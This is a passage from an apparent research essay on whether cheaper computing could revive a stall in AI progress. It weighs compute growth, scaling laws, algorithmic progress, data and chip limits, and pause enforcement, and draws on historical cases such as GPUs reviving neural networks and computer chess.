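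The change wouldn't be immediate. In the equation for A, progress adjusts more slowly when compute grows slowly. If the adjustment took six months at 3.3-fold growth, it would take a little over two years at 1.3-fold. A commenter on Nesov's essay similarly guessed, without using the equation, that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff. Developers would still have discoveries to exploit and could learn to use their existing chips better. Continued progress in the first year or two would therefore be weak evidence that a spending freeze was harmless.

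### Three ways the forecast has dated

Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and found a doubling time since 2024 of 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old set. The revision alone raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. But even a doubling every 109 days is about twice as fast as a doubling every seven months.

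On the seven-month trend, AI in late 2025 was about six doublings away from completing one-month tasks at 50% reliability. If each doubling took 89 days, six would take a year and a half. That would bring the milestone forward to 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins, so the slowdown would delay only longer tasks or those requiring higher reliability.

It is less clear what the faster pace means for a spending freeze. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which is too slow to explain horizons growing 17-fold a year under the old ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. If each unit of compute growth now brings twice as much horizon growth, horizons could double about every 15 months on flat budgets, instead of every 2.6 years.

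That would be risky to count on. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that part of the recent progress comes from expanding reinforcement learning, which began with far less compute than pretraining. At the time, he saw room to increase reinforcement learning compute roughly tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of total training compute, developers can expand it only by buying more compute. Ord therefore expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with little in 2026. Capability did keep rising quickly through late 2026, as he expected, but many people who foresaw no slowdown expected that too. Naam's reading of OpenAI's research tasks also suggests that time horizons for real work have grown more slowly than the ones METR measures.

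AI may also be taking over part of the research. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this in their main model by assuming that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress. An appendix adds human researchers, giving labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, a small difference.

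With budgets frozen and compute growing 1.3-fold a year, labour matters much more in the same equation:

| Growth in research labour, human and AI | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 years |
| Doubles each year | 1.9 years |
| Grows tenfold each year | 10 months |

The bottom row is almost as fast as the old trend, without any growth in spending. That result depends on an equation in which enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of experiments. If some experiments need more compute, the gains would run out. As for the growth of AI labour, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Using more agents isn't the same as getting more research done, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI adds nothing to research.

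OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since September 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a projection of $121 billion by 2028. If that is a yearly figure, spending would rise about 56% a year between 2026 and 2028. If chips also provide 30% more compute per dollar each year, OpenAI's compute would double every year, rather than every six months as it would with fourfold yearly growth. So even the larger plans imply a slowdown, though AI companies have tended to revise such plans before the target date.

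In this model, one more year at the old pace before budgets freeze gives 1.7 doublings of the horizon. The same progress would take four and a half years under frozen budgets.

### Slowdowns that people expected earlier

Forecasts that compute growth was about to end have a poor record. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the slowdown might already have begun because training was becoming too expensive, AI chips were scarce and very large models caused data congestion between processors. CSET thought developers would almost certainly be unable to solve all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's pace of growth.

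Training compute has kept growing at roughly its earlier pace. By CSET's figures, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that made deep learning popular, or growth of 5.3-fold a year. Growth since then has been about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of four- to sixfold. A broader series in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) shows growth of 4.1-fold a year since 2010. CSET was right about the obstacles but underestimated how much money and engineering companies would put into overcoming them. It also expected better hardware and algorithms to make up for only part of a slowdown, and nothing since has tested that.

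Edelman and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, argue that scaling will slow even if nobody runs out of money. In their view, investors will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step also takes longer to build than the last. Renting a few chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a large new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five.

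Their best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. When they wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. They say the effect could be half as large. They note that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their chips for training.

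Investors have since been less cautious than this argument implies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs and about $15.2 billion for five data centres before the buildings existed. Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover much of the loss if payments stopped, which made lenders more willing to lend. But investors also lent $4.5 billion for the TPUs without that protection, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%.

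That weakens the claim that investors will wait for results, at least at this scale. It does not speed up the construction of chip factories, which Edelman and Ho expected to become the main delay only when a single company's compute cost around $300 billion.

### How quickly would growth fade?

World computing capacity is already growing more slowly than the leading developers' training runs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence wasn't statistically significant and could reflect the wait for Nvidia's next chips. If price-performance improves 30% a year, higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9, so a spending freeze would remove about 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

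Leading developers have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they would reach about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would have to slow to the industry's rate even if spending never stalled. If spending froze, they could still grow somewhat by taking some of the share that others hold.

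Flat spending also isn't the same as a flat stock of chips. When purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year, all the chips ever sold add up to only about 13 months of purchases at the latest rate. Another year of purchases at that rate would therefore almost double the stock, even without better chips. If buyers kept spending the same amount, chips improved 30% a year and owners kept the old ones running, installed compute would grow as follows:

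| Years after spending levels off | Installed compute (1 = at the freeze) | Growth during that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0-fold |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.5-fold |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.4-fold |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.4-fold |

Total compute would grow tenfold in about five years, while price-performance alone would take nearly nine years to improve that much. If every chip from before the spending freeze were retired by the fifth year, total compute would still be about 9.5 times its starting level, because those chips would by then be a small part of the total.

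Nesov's projection leaves out this growing stock of chips because he holds constant the cost of one training system rather than yearly spending. His projection is more accurate for the largest single training run, since it is difficult to combine chips of different generations in several places. The growing stock would be easier to use for inference and for the many smaller experiments behind algorithmic progress. Owners would also need enough electricity to run old and new chips at the same time.

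This would require spending to hold steady at a very high level. Epoch AI put yearly investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and investors who had lost faith in larger models might not keep paying that much. If purchases fell by half and stayed there, installed compute would rise a little under sixfold in five years instead of tenfold. Contracts would delay some of the cuts. Anthropic, for example, has committed to lease its TPUs for five years, so it would owe the payments even if its models stopped improving.

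## Which kinds of stall could cheaper computing end?

Cheaper computing would help most if progress stalled because developers were short of money. If they were instead short of data, ideas, chips or permission, it would help only as far as extra computing could make up for what they lacked.

### From a lower price to a better model

When computing gets cheaper, a developer can build a more capable model for the same money or offer the existing capability for less. Suppose a model uses $100 of computing to check a company's contracts. If the price of computing halves, the same check costs $50, and smaller firms may start to buy it. That spreads AI without making it more capable, so it wouldn't end a stall on its own. To get a better check, the company would have to keep paying $100 and use the extra computing to look for errors the first check missed.

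The most direct way for developers to turn cheap computing into more capable models is to make training runs larger. They can also run more experiments to find better methods, extend reinforcement learning, or have existing models write synthetic training data for later models. A model can use more computation on each answer by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. If lower prices attract enough new customers, the revenue can pay for more computing for all of these uses.

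Some computing serves two of these purposes. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference for customers from inference inside a laboratory's own training programme. A laboratory could run a model for a long time on hard problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them quickly. It would pay for the long reasoning once, whereas a customer who needs such reasoning pays for it each time they want an answer.

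### How far does ten times the compute go?

Scaling laws often split a model's loss into two parts:

loss = floor + A × compute^(−a)

No model can get below the floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second part is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and the exponent a determines how fast it shrinks. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute gives the 11% cut mentioned earlier, since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89, but the cut applies only to the reducible part. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the floor at 1.9 for their own small language models. With that floor, ten times the compute would lower a total loss of 2.4 only to about 2.35.

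An exponent of 0.05 is on the low side. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 and cite other work with values from 0.092 to 0.154. Part of the difference may come from the floor, since a loss that includes it falls by a smaller percentage. The choice matters a great deal for anyone waiting for cheaper hardware:

| Exponent | Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | Years to get it from hardware improving 30% a year |
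|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000× | 53 |
| 0.093 | 19% | 1,700× | 28 |
| 0.154 | 30% | 90× | 17 |

Lower loss doesn't translate simply into capability. Loss is an average over every word in a text, and most words are easy to predict, while a proof or a program can fail at a single step. Test scores also follow an S-shaped curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such a curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index:

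score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%. With methods fixed, they estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 0.39 to C. On a hypothetical benchmark with an α of 5, five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, might score 2%, 13%, 50%, 87% and 98%. Someone following only that benchmark would see a stall at either end and a breakthrough in the middle, although capability rose by the same amount each time.

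When Ho and colleagues wrote, the best models were gaining 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, ten times the compute added about as much capability as eight months of progress. Hardware that improves 30% a year takes nearly nine years to provide ten times the compute. The eight-month estimate comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, and using any one of them alone gives between six and ten months.

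### If budgets stop growing

A developer on a fixed budget can use cheaper computing in all these ways, but only at the slow pace of the price trend. Whether budgets start growing again depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose chips do 30% more work per dollar after a year, and AI companies cut their prices by 23% to match. If customers then use 48% more, revenue rises by 14%. Companies that raised their budgets by the same 14% each year could increase their compute by 48% a year and get ten times as much in about six years, compared with nearly nine on a fixed budget. But if customers use less than 30% more, revenue falls, and cheaper computing makes the shortage of money worse.

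Computing stayed scarce in 2026 even as token prices fell by more than half, which suggests that demand grew as prices dropped. But models were also improving, which may have raised demand too, and that wouldn't happen in a stall.

Most of the recent fall in AI prices didn't come from hardware. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering.

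Some of that fall came from sellers accepting thinner margins. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these models, so competition keeps markups low. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a remaining improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods. If hardware contributes another 1.3-fold a year, it accounts for only about a fifth of the technical gain on a logarithmic scale.

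The threefold rate might not survive a stall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay whose author claims no expertise in training models, attributes most of it to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their output reach scores that once required a large model. If the largest models stopped improving, the small ones could catch up but would then have no better model to learn from.

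The price of reaching any given score was falling, but the cost of running the most capable models rose three- to eighteenfold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per test. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether such costs would remain a burden. Ord had complained in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that almost nobody was asking how much it cost to have AI systems complete ever longer tasks.

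Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out Ord's argument and replies to it. Ord holds that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which costs money at every use. He also thinks reinforcement learning scales poorly. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, a 100-fold increase in computation per answer raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which implies that matching the larger gain would take a 10,000-fold increase.

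Epoch AI considers this evidence thin because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts have few data points. Its main reply is that high costs don't last. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. Each token was more expensive in December, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. If a task first costs $50,000 and the price falls tenfold a year, it costs $500 after two years.

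Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that AI's costs have risen relative to the cost of human labour, which is the comparison that matters to a buyer. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost for a task hadn't risen from one leading model to the next. When it capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a longer task takes more computing, just as it takes a person more hours, and that this needn't make AI less competitive.

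Redwood Research's comparison answers much of Ord's worry, at least on past data. The worry would be more justified in a stall, because the rapid fall in costs depends on better methods. If hardware gains of 30% a year were the only improvement, the cost of the $50,000 task would take more than 17 years to fall to $500.

### If useful data run out

The best amount of training data for a model grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. *Slowdown After 2028* applies this to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters (the numbers that make up the model) for each token. They need less compute than ordinary models to reach a given loss, but more data. If one thirty-second of the model is active at a time, the best dataset has about six times as many tokens per active parameter as for an ordinary model.

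A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before low-quality text was removed.

Developers can train on the same text several times. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which about five passes over a dataset were nearly as good as fresh text, and up to 15 still helped somewhat. By that measure, 100 trillion good tokens might be just enough for the larger run. A commenter on the essay doubted this because the experiment used datasets of under a trillion tokens. A much larger dataset already contains the same ideas many times in different words, so repeating it could teach a model less.

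If compute grew only as fast as hardware improves, data would be less of a problem. When compute grows 30% a year, the data needed grows only 14% a year, but it more than doubles each year when compute grows fivefold annually.

Cheap computing can also replace some of the missing text, by producing synthetic data or extending reinforcement learning. Distillation on its own mostly provides the same capability with less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, was trained to imitate a larger model. It kept 97% of that model's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, but it didn't surpass the larger model. Reinforcement learning can improve on existing capability because the feedback comes from outside the model, for example from running tests on a program it wrote.

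It was uncertain in 2025 how much further this could go. *Slowdown After 2028* describes another experiment, in which models did better after reinforcement learning if they had only a few attempts at each problem. The original models overtook them when both had more attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. This suggests that the training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Epoch AI maintains that reinforcement learning has also enabled models to complete tasks they had previously failed at, however much computation they used per answer. The large gains in capability since 2025 fit Epoch AI's view better, although some of them may come from improvements in pretraining over the same period.

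Cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of human expertise. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge points to what laboratories spend on people who write and label training material. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the companies that supply this material, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Cheap computing also doesn't help much in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

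### If researchers run short of ideas

Cheaper computing can't supply ideas directly, but it lets researchers run more experiments. To find out how much this matters, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. He then estimated the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. For nine of the 36, or 25%, the experiments used a negligible number of operations. These nine were faster ways to do the same calculations, so researchers could check them without training whole models, although some needed many chips at once.

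For the rest, the compute used rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Price-performance rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on such experiments must have nearly doubled each year. If research requires this growth, a frozen budget would pay for about half as many innovations each year as the year before, even as chips improved.

But researchers may simply have used the compute they had. About half of the innovations took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a similar share needed no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its peak could do that in a little over a day. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

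His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at large scale, and they cover only methods that developers published. The experiments that companies need to run before committing to a very large model could take far more compute. His evidence therefore shows that discoveries can be made with little compute more clearly than it shows how many a laboratory would make if its compute stopped growing.

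Gundlach and colleagues found evidence for Davidson's point that some methods help more in larger training runs. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements. Most of the changes saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

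If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a large training run in 2023, the early transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. A better balance between model size and data, which developers adopted around 2022, multiplies efficiency by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A developer who used only 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained 20-fold from all the new methods of that period, compared with about 3,360-fold at the larger scale.

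If that is right, cheaper computing would make existing methods more valuable and could make ideas work that looked poor in small experiments, as some people believe happened with neural networks. However, the largest transformer in the scaling tests had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that such results involve extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that capability had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than larger scale.

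Nanochat, a small modern model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that this 600-fold fall combines a factor of 6 from hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips, and 8 from better data. Only the total was measured, and this is a single case, but the guess illustrates how much of "algorithmic progress" may have little to do with algorithms.

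### Why do estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much?

Estimates of how much compute better methods save each year run from about threefold to about 60-fold.

| Source | Yearly improvement | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Best models at release |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Best guess for all training |
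| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16–60× | 2–200× | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 |

The highest figures, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead measure how quickly later developers reached an existing level of capability with less compute. Those developers could distil an existing model and copy methods that had already worked, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly the best model would improve if its developer's compute stopped growing.

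The threefold estimate ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it excludes reasoning models. Higher estimates that include them may partly reflect developers tuning models to do well on benchmarks.

Much of the remaining spread in estimates comes from having little data. For *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, MIRI fitted separate trends at a dozen levels of capability and got estimates from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, some based on only two models. The median was 16-fold, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. A commenter objected that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute were distorting the result. Excluding them lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged.

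Ho and colleagues had a different difficulty. They first estimated how much capability rises with compute, then converted the rest of the improvement into saved compute:

yearly saving = e^(yearly gain from better methods ÷ gain per unit of log compute)

With central values of 0.297 and 0.168, this gives a factor of about six. Because the ratio is in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects. The factor is four using only the Llama 2 models and twenty using only Llama 3.1.

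Scale-dependent methods also make measured progress depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger modern models improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even though the developer has only scaled up one fixed method. The same series shows no improvement relative to an ordinary transformer.

For a stall in compute, the more useful number is the yearly gain in capability at constant compute. Ho and colleagues estimate this gain at about 0.3 units, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, out of total growth of 0.55. By that estimate, more than half of the progress would continue. That is probably too optimistic for a long stall, because their calculation assumes that methods help equally at every scale and that researchers keep finding new ones at the old rate.

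### If chips or power are scarce

A lower price may not help end a stall when developers have already bought every chip that factories can make. If Nvidia halved its margin in such a shortage, its customers would save money but get no more computing in total. Total computing would then depend on how much engineers get from each wafer of silicon, gigabyte of fast memory or megawatt of power.

A chip that costs half as much but needs the same amount of memory does not relieve a memory shortage. New designs must also be made in the same factories as old ones, so even an excellent chip could take years to add much to total computing capacity.

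Better methods take effect faster than new hardware because they apply to chips that developers already own. If a distilled model gives equally good answers with a third of the computing, two-thirds of the chips that served the original model become free for training or research. But customers might use up that capacity by asking for more answers, in which case AI use would grow without AI becoming more capable.

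### If developers stop on purpose

Cheaper computing can't end a deliberate pause unless somebody breaks the agreement, because developers could already afford larger models. But it does make the agreement harder to enforce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that hardware price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year and the efficiency of methods improves threefold, which together cut the cost of a given capability 3.9-fold a year. After five years, a model that originally cost $100 million to train would cost about $110,000. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller amounts of computing, or monitor very broadly from the start. If the pause slowed the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the model would still cost only about $3.5 million after five years.

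A common objection to a pause is that it creates a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that the rules prevent developers from using and that they could exploit as soon as the rules changed. Suppose an agreement stops larger training runs for five years but lets companies keep selling their existing models. If installed capacity grew 2.5-fold a year to serve customers, it would be nearly 100 times as large by the end. A developer could move its share from inference to training fairly quickly. Its first new model might use a hundred times the compute of its last one, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study any models in between. Five years of better methods would make the jump larger.

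For that to happen, customers would have to keep buying far more computing for models that had stopped improving. By the earlier calculation, the installed stock would grow about tenfold in five years if spending stayed flat. If demand collapsed, customers would add few chips. By the end of a five-year pause, the chips from before it would be at least five years old, and many would have failed or become too expensive to run. Chip makers would also have less money for research. If they halved research spending at the outset, the earlier estimate from transistor density implies that price-performance would rise only about 1.9-fold in five years, instead of 3.7-fold. Builders would have abandoned data centres and chip factories that take years to complete. Training runs would therefore grow gradually after the pause.

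Even after the hundredfold jump, developers would have far less training compute than if it had kept growing fivefold a year, which would multiply it more than 3,000-fold in five years. The danger comes from how suddenly compute would increase, and it depends heavily on the terms and length of the pause. A limit on training alone would lead to a much larger jump when it ended than one that also discouraged companies from buying chips. On these assumptions, a one-year pause would lead to at most a 2.5-fold jump, which is less than seven months of growth at the old rate. Regulators could also raise the limit in steps so that developers increased their training compute gradually, provided that regulators could still enforce each step.

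## Has new hardware revived stalled AI research before?

New hardware has revived a neglected line of AI research at least once. Neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all modern AI, were unfashionable until researchers began training them on graphics chips in the late 2000s. Large datasets and better training methods also helped. About five years passed between the first convenient tools for programming those chips and the result that convinced most of the field. Computer chess is a weaker example because it was already improving steadily before IBM built special chips for it. The special computers that companies built for AI in the 1980s did not revive any stalled research.

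### Neural networks before graphics chips

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights and adds the results. The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces this method to 1963. By 1989 researchers had applied it to convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. Most of the field took more than two further decades to accept deep networks, which have many layers, as a promising direction.

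Only this approach had stalled, as AI researchers were still making progress with other methods. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes how researchers had moved towards increasingly complex techniques on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. Hardly anyone had tried making a plain network much bigger, because training it could take weeks or months on a CPU. Dividing the work among many computers was also difficult, because exchanging results took so much time.

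### What graphics chips changed

GPUs have many small arithmetic units that work at the same time, which suits neural networks. Researchers ran small networks on them as early as 2005, but they had to write every calculation as a graphics operation, and the speed gains were modest. The chips also needed new software to be useful. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language that let researchers write ordinary calculations for its GPUs.

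Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared a GTX 280, a consumer graphics card, with a dual-core CPU. The card trained fully connected networks 12 to 72 times as fast, with the largest gains for the largest networks. To get this speed, they kept all the weights on the card throughout training, because when they sent two matrices to the card, multiplied them and fetched the answer, the multiplication took only 0.5% of the time. A network with 100 million weights then took about a day to train instead of several weeks. Earlier networks of the same type had about 2 to 4 million weights.

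Raina and colleagues mainly measured speed. A year later, Cireşan and colleagues used the same model of GPU to see what a bigger network could do. They trained a plain network with 12 million weights for 114.5 hours, and it misclassified 0.35% of the MNIST test digits. The GPU did most of the computation 40 times as fast as a CPU, which would have needed about six months to train the same network.

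The previous record was an error rate of 0.39%. The new network made four fewer mistakes on a test of 10,000 digits, which is too small a difference to show that it was better. The more important finding was that an old, simple method could match much more elaborate ones with enough computing power.

CPUs had also become at least 20 times as fast since researchers first tried such networks on MNIST more than a decade earlier. Together with the 40-fold gain from switching to GPUs, this increased the available speed about 800-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch accounts for about 55% of the increase and faster CPUs for 45%. At today's rate of improvement of 30% a year, another 40-fold gain would take 14 years.

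In early 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, by the same group, reported record results from convolutional networks on MNIST and two tests of object recognition. All three datasets were small. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) applied the approach to about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Its network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

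| Work | Hardware | Speed-up over a CPU | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | One GTX 280 | 12–72× | About a day | Training of a network with 100 million weights |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | One GTX 280 | 40× | 4.8 days | 0.35% error on MNIST |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Two GTX 580s | – | 5–6 days | 15.3% error on ImageNet |

### How much of the revival was due to hardware?

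AlexNet also needed the ImageNet photographs. A network with 60 million weights could easily have memorised a small dataset instead of learning anything general. Cireşan and colleagues had avoided this with their smaller network by slightly stretching, rotating and distorting the digits before every pass, so that it rarely trained on the same image twice. ImageNet also made the advantage of large networks hard to dispute, which MNIST couldn't do because the best methods differed by only a few misclassified digits.

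Better training methods mattered as well. AlexNet's designers used units whose output keeps rising with their input, which speeds up learning, and they randomly switched off some units during training to discourage memorisation. They changed so many things at once that nobody can cleanly separate the contributions of hardware, data and methods. GPUs were probably necessary for a small research group to get this result in 2012, but they weren't enough, since CUDA had already been available for five years.

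A rich company may not have needed GPUs. AlexNet trained on two cards that cost about $500 each when they came out. If each did the work of 40 to 70 CPUs, as in the earlier tests, a cluster of roughly 80 to 140 CPUs could have done the same arithmetic in the same time, although connecting them efficiently would have been hard. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. Hooker reports that another team managed the same task a year later with a handful of GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) calls using more machines "scaling out" and using faster chips "scaling up".

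The low price let a few academics test an unpopular idea without persuading anyone to pay for a large cluster. That makes the case a less direct precedent for a stall among today's leading developers, who already spend billions of dollars on computing and have tried their main ideas at large scale. Cheaper chips might still help outsiders test ideas that the large companies have ignored.

People who played video games, not AI researchers, paid to develop those chips, and their spending didn't depend on whether neural networks worked. Earlier attempts to build chips specifically for neural networks had mostly failed because, as Hooker points out, there were too few customers to cover the cost. Chip research now depends far more on AI spending, so a stall in AI could slow it too.

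### Computer chess

Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluate the positions they reach. The number of positions grows quickly with each extra turn. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. Players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about 76% against them.

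IBM's chess computer Deep Blue relied on special hardware to look further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that its designers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. The finished machine had 480 special processors and examined 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in one game in 1996 and in a match in 1997.

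But computer chess hadn't stalled. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, finds that programs had improved by about 50 points a year for four decades, and fairly smoothly for most of that time. At that rate, special chips that made a machine ten times as fast would have brought the victory forward by about four years. That lead would matter to competing teams, but the chips would have sped up a field that was already advancing.

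Chess is a good field for separating the effects of hardware and software, because anyone can change one while keeping the other fixed. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson had versions of his program Belle that searched different numbers of turns ahead play each other. Each extra turn added about 200 rating points, and somewhat less once the program was strong. Searching one more turn requires about six times the speed, so ten times the speed would add about 257 points, close to what IBM's engineers assumed.

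Better software could add as much. On identical computers, a later version of the program Rybka was about 200 points stronger than the 2006 version. Thompson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 home computer, several years before Deep Blue won with far more powerful hardware. In hindsight, Deep Blue's special chips made up for software that nobody had written yet. But programmers may not have been able to write that software in 1994, since they developed it with the help of much faster computers.

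The period after 1997 more closely resembles a freeze in spending. The cost of the computers people used for top-level chess peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell. Yet the best programs on a Swedish rating list ran on ordinary processors and gained about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Progress continued without larger budgets because computers got cheaper and programs got better.

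This gives some support to the idea that cheaper hardware can keep a field moving. But by Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar was growing more than twice as fast then as it has for AI chips. Chess programmers also had a clear goal and could test a new idea by having the program play thousands of games, whereas new ideas for a general-purpose AI model are much harder to test.

### Special computers for symbolic AI

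In the early 1980s most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which people write facts and rules for a computer to apply. They usually programmed in Lisp or Prolog, languages that suit logical expressions. Companies such as Symbolics sold Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp quickly. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build powerful parallel computers for logic programming.

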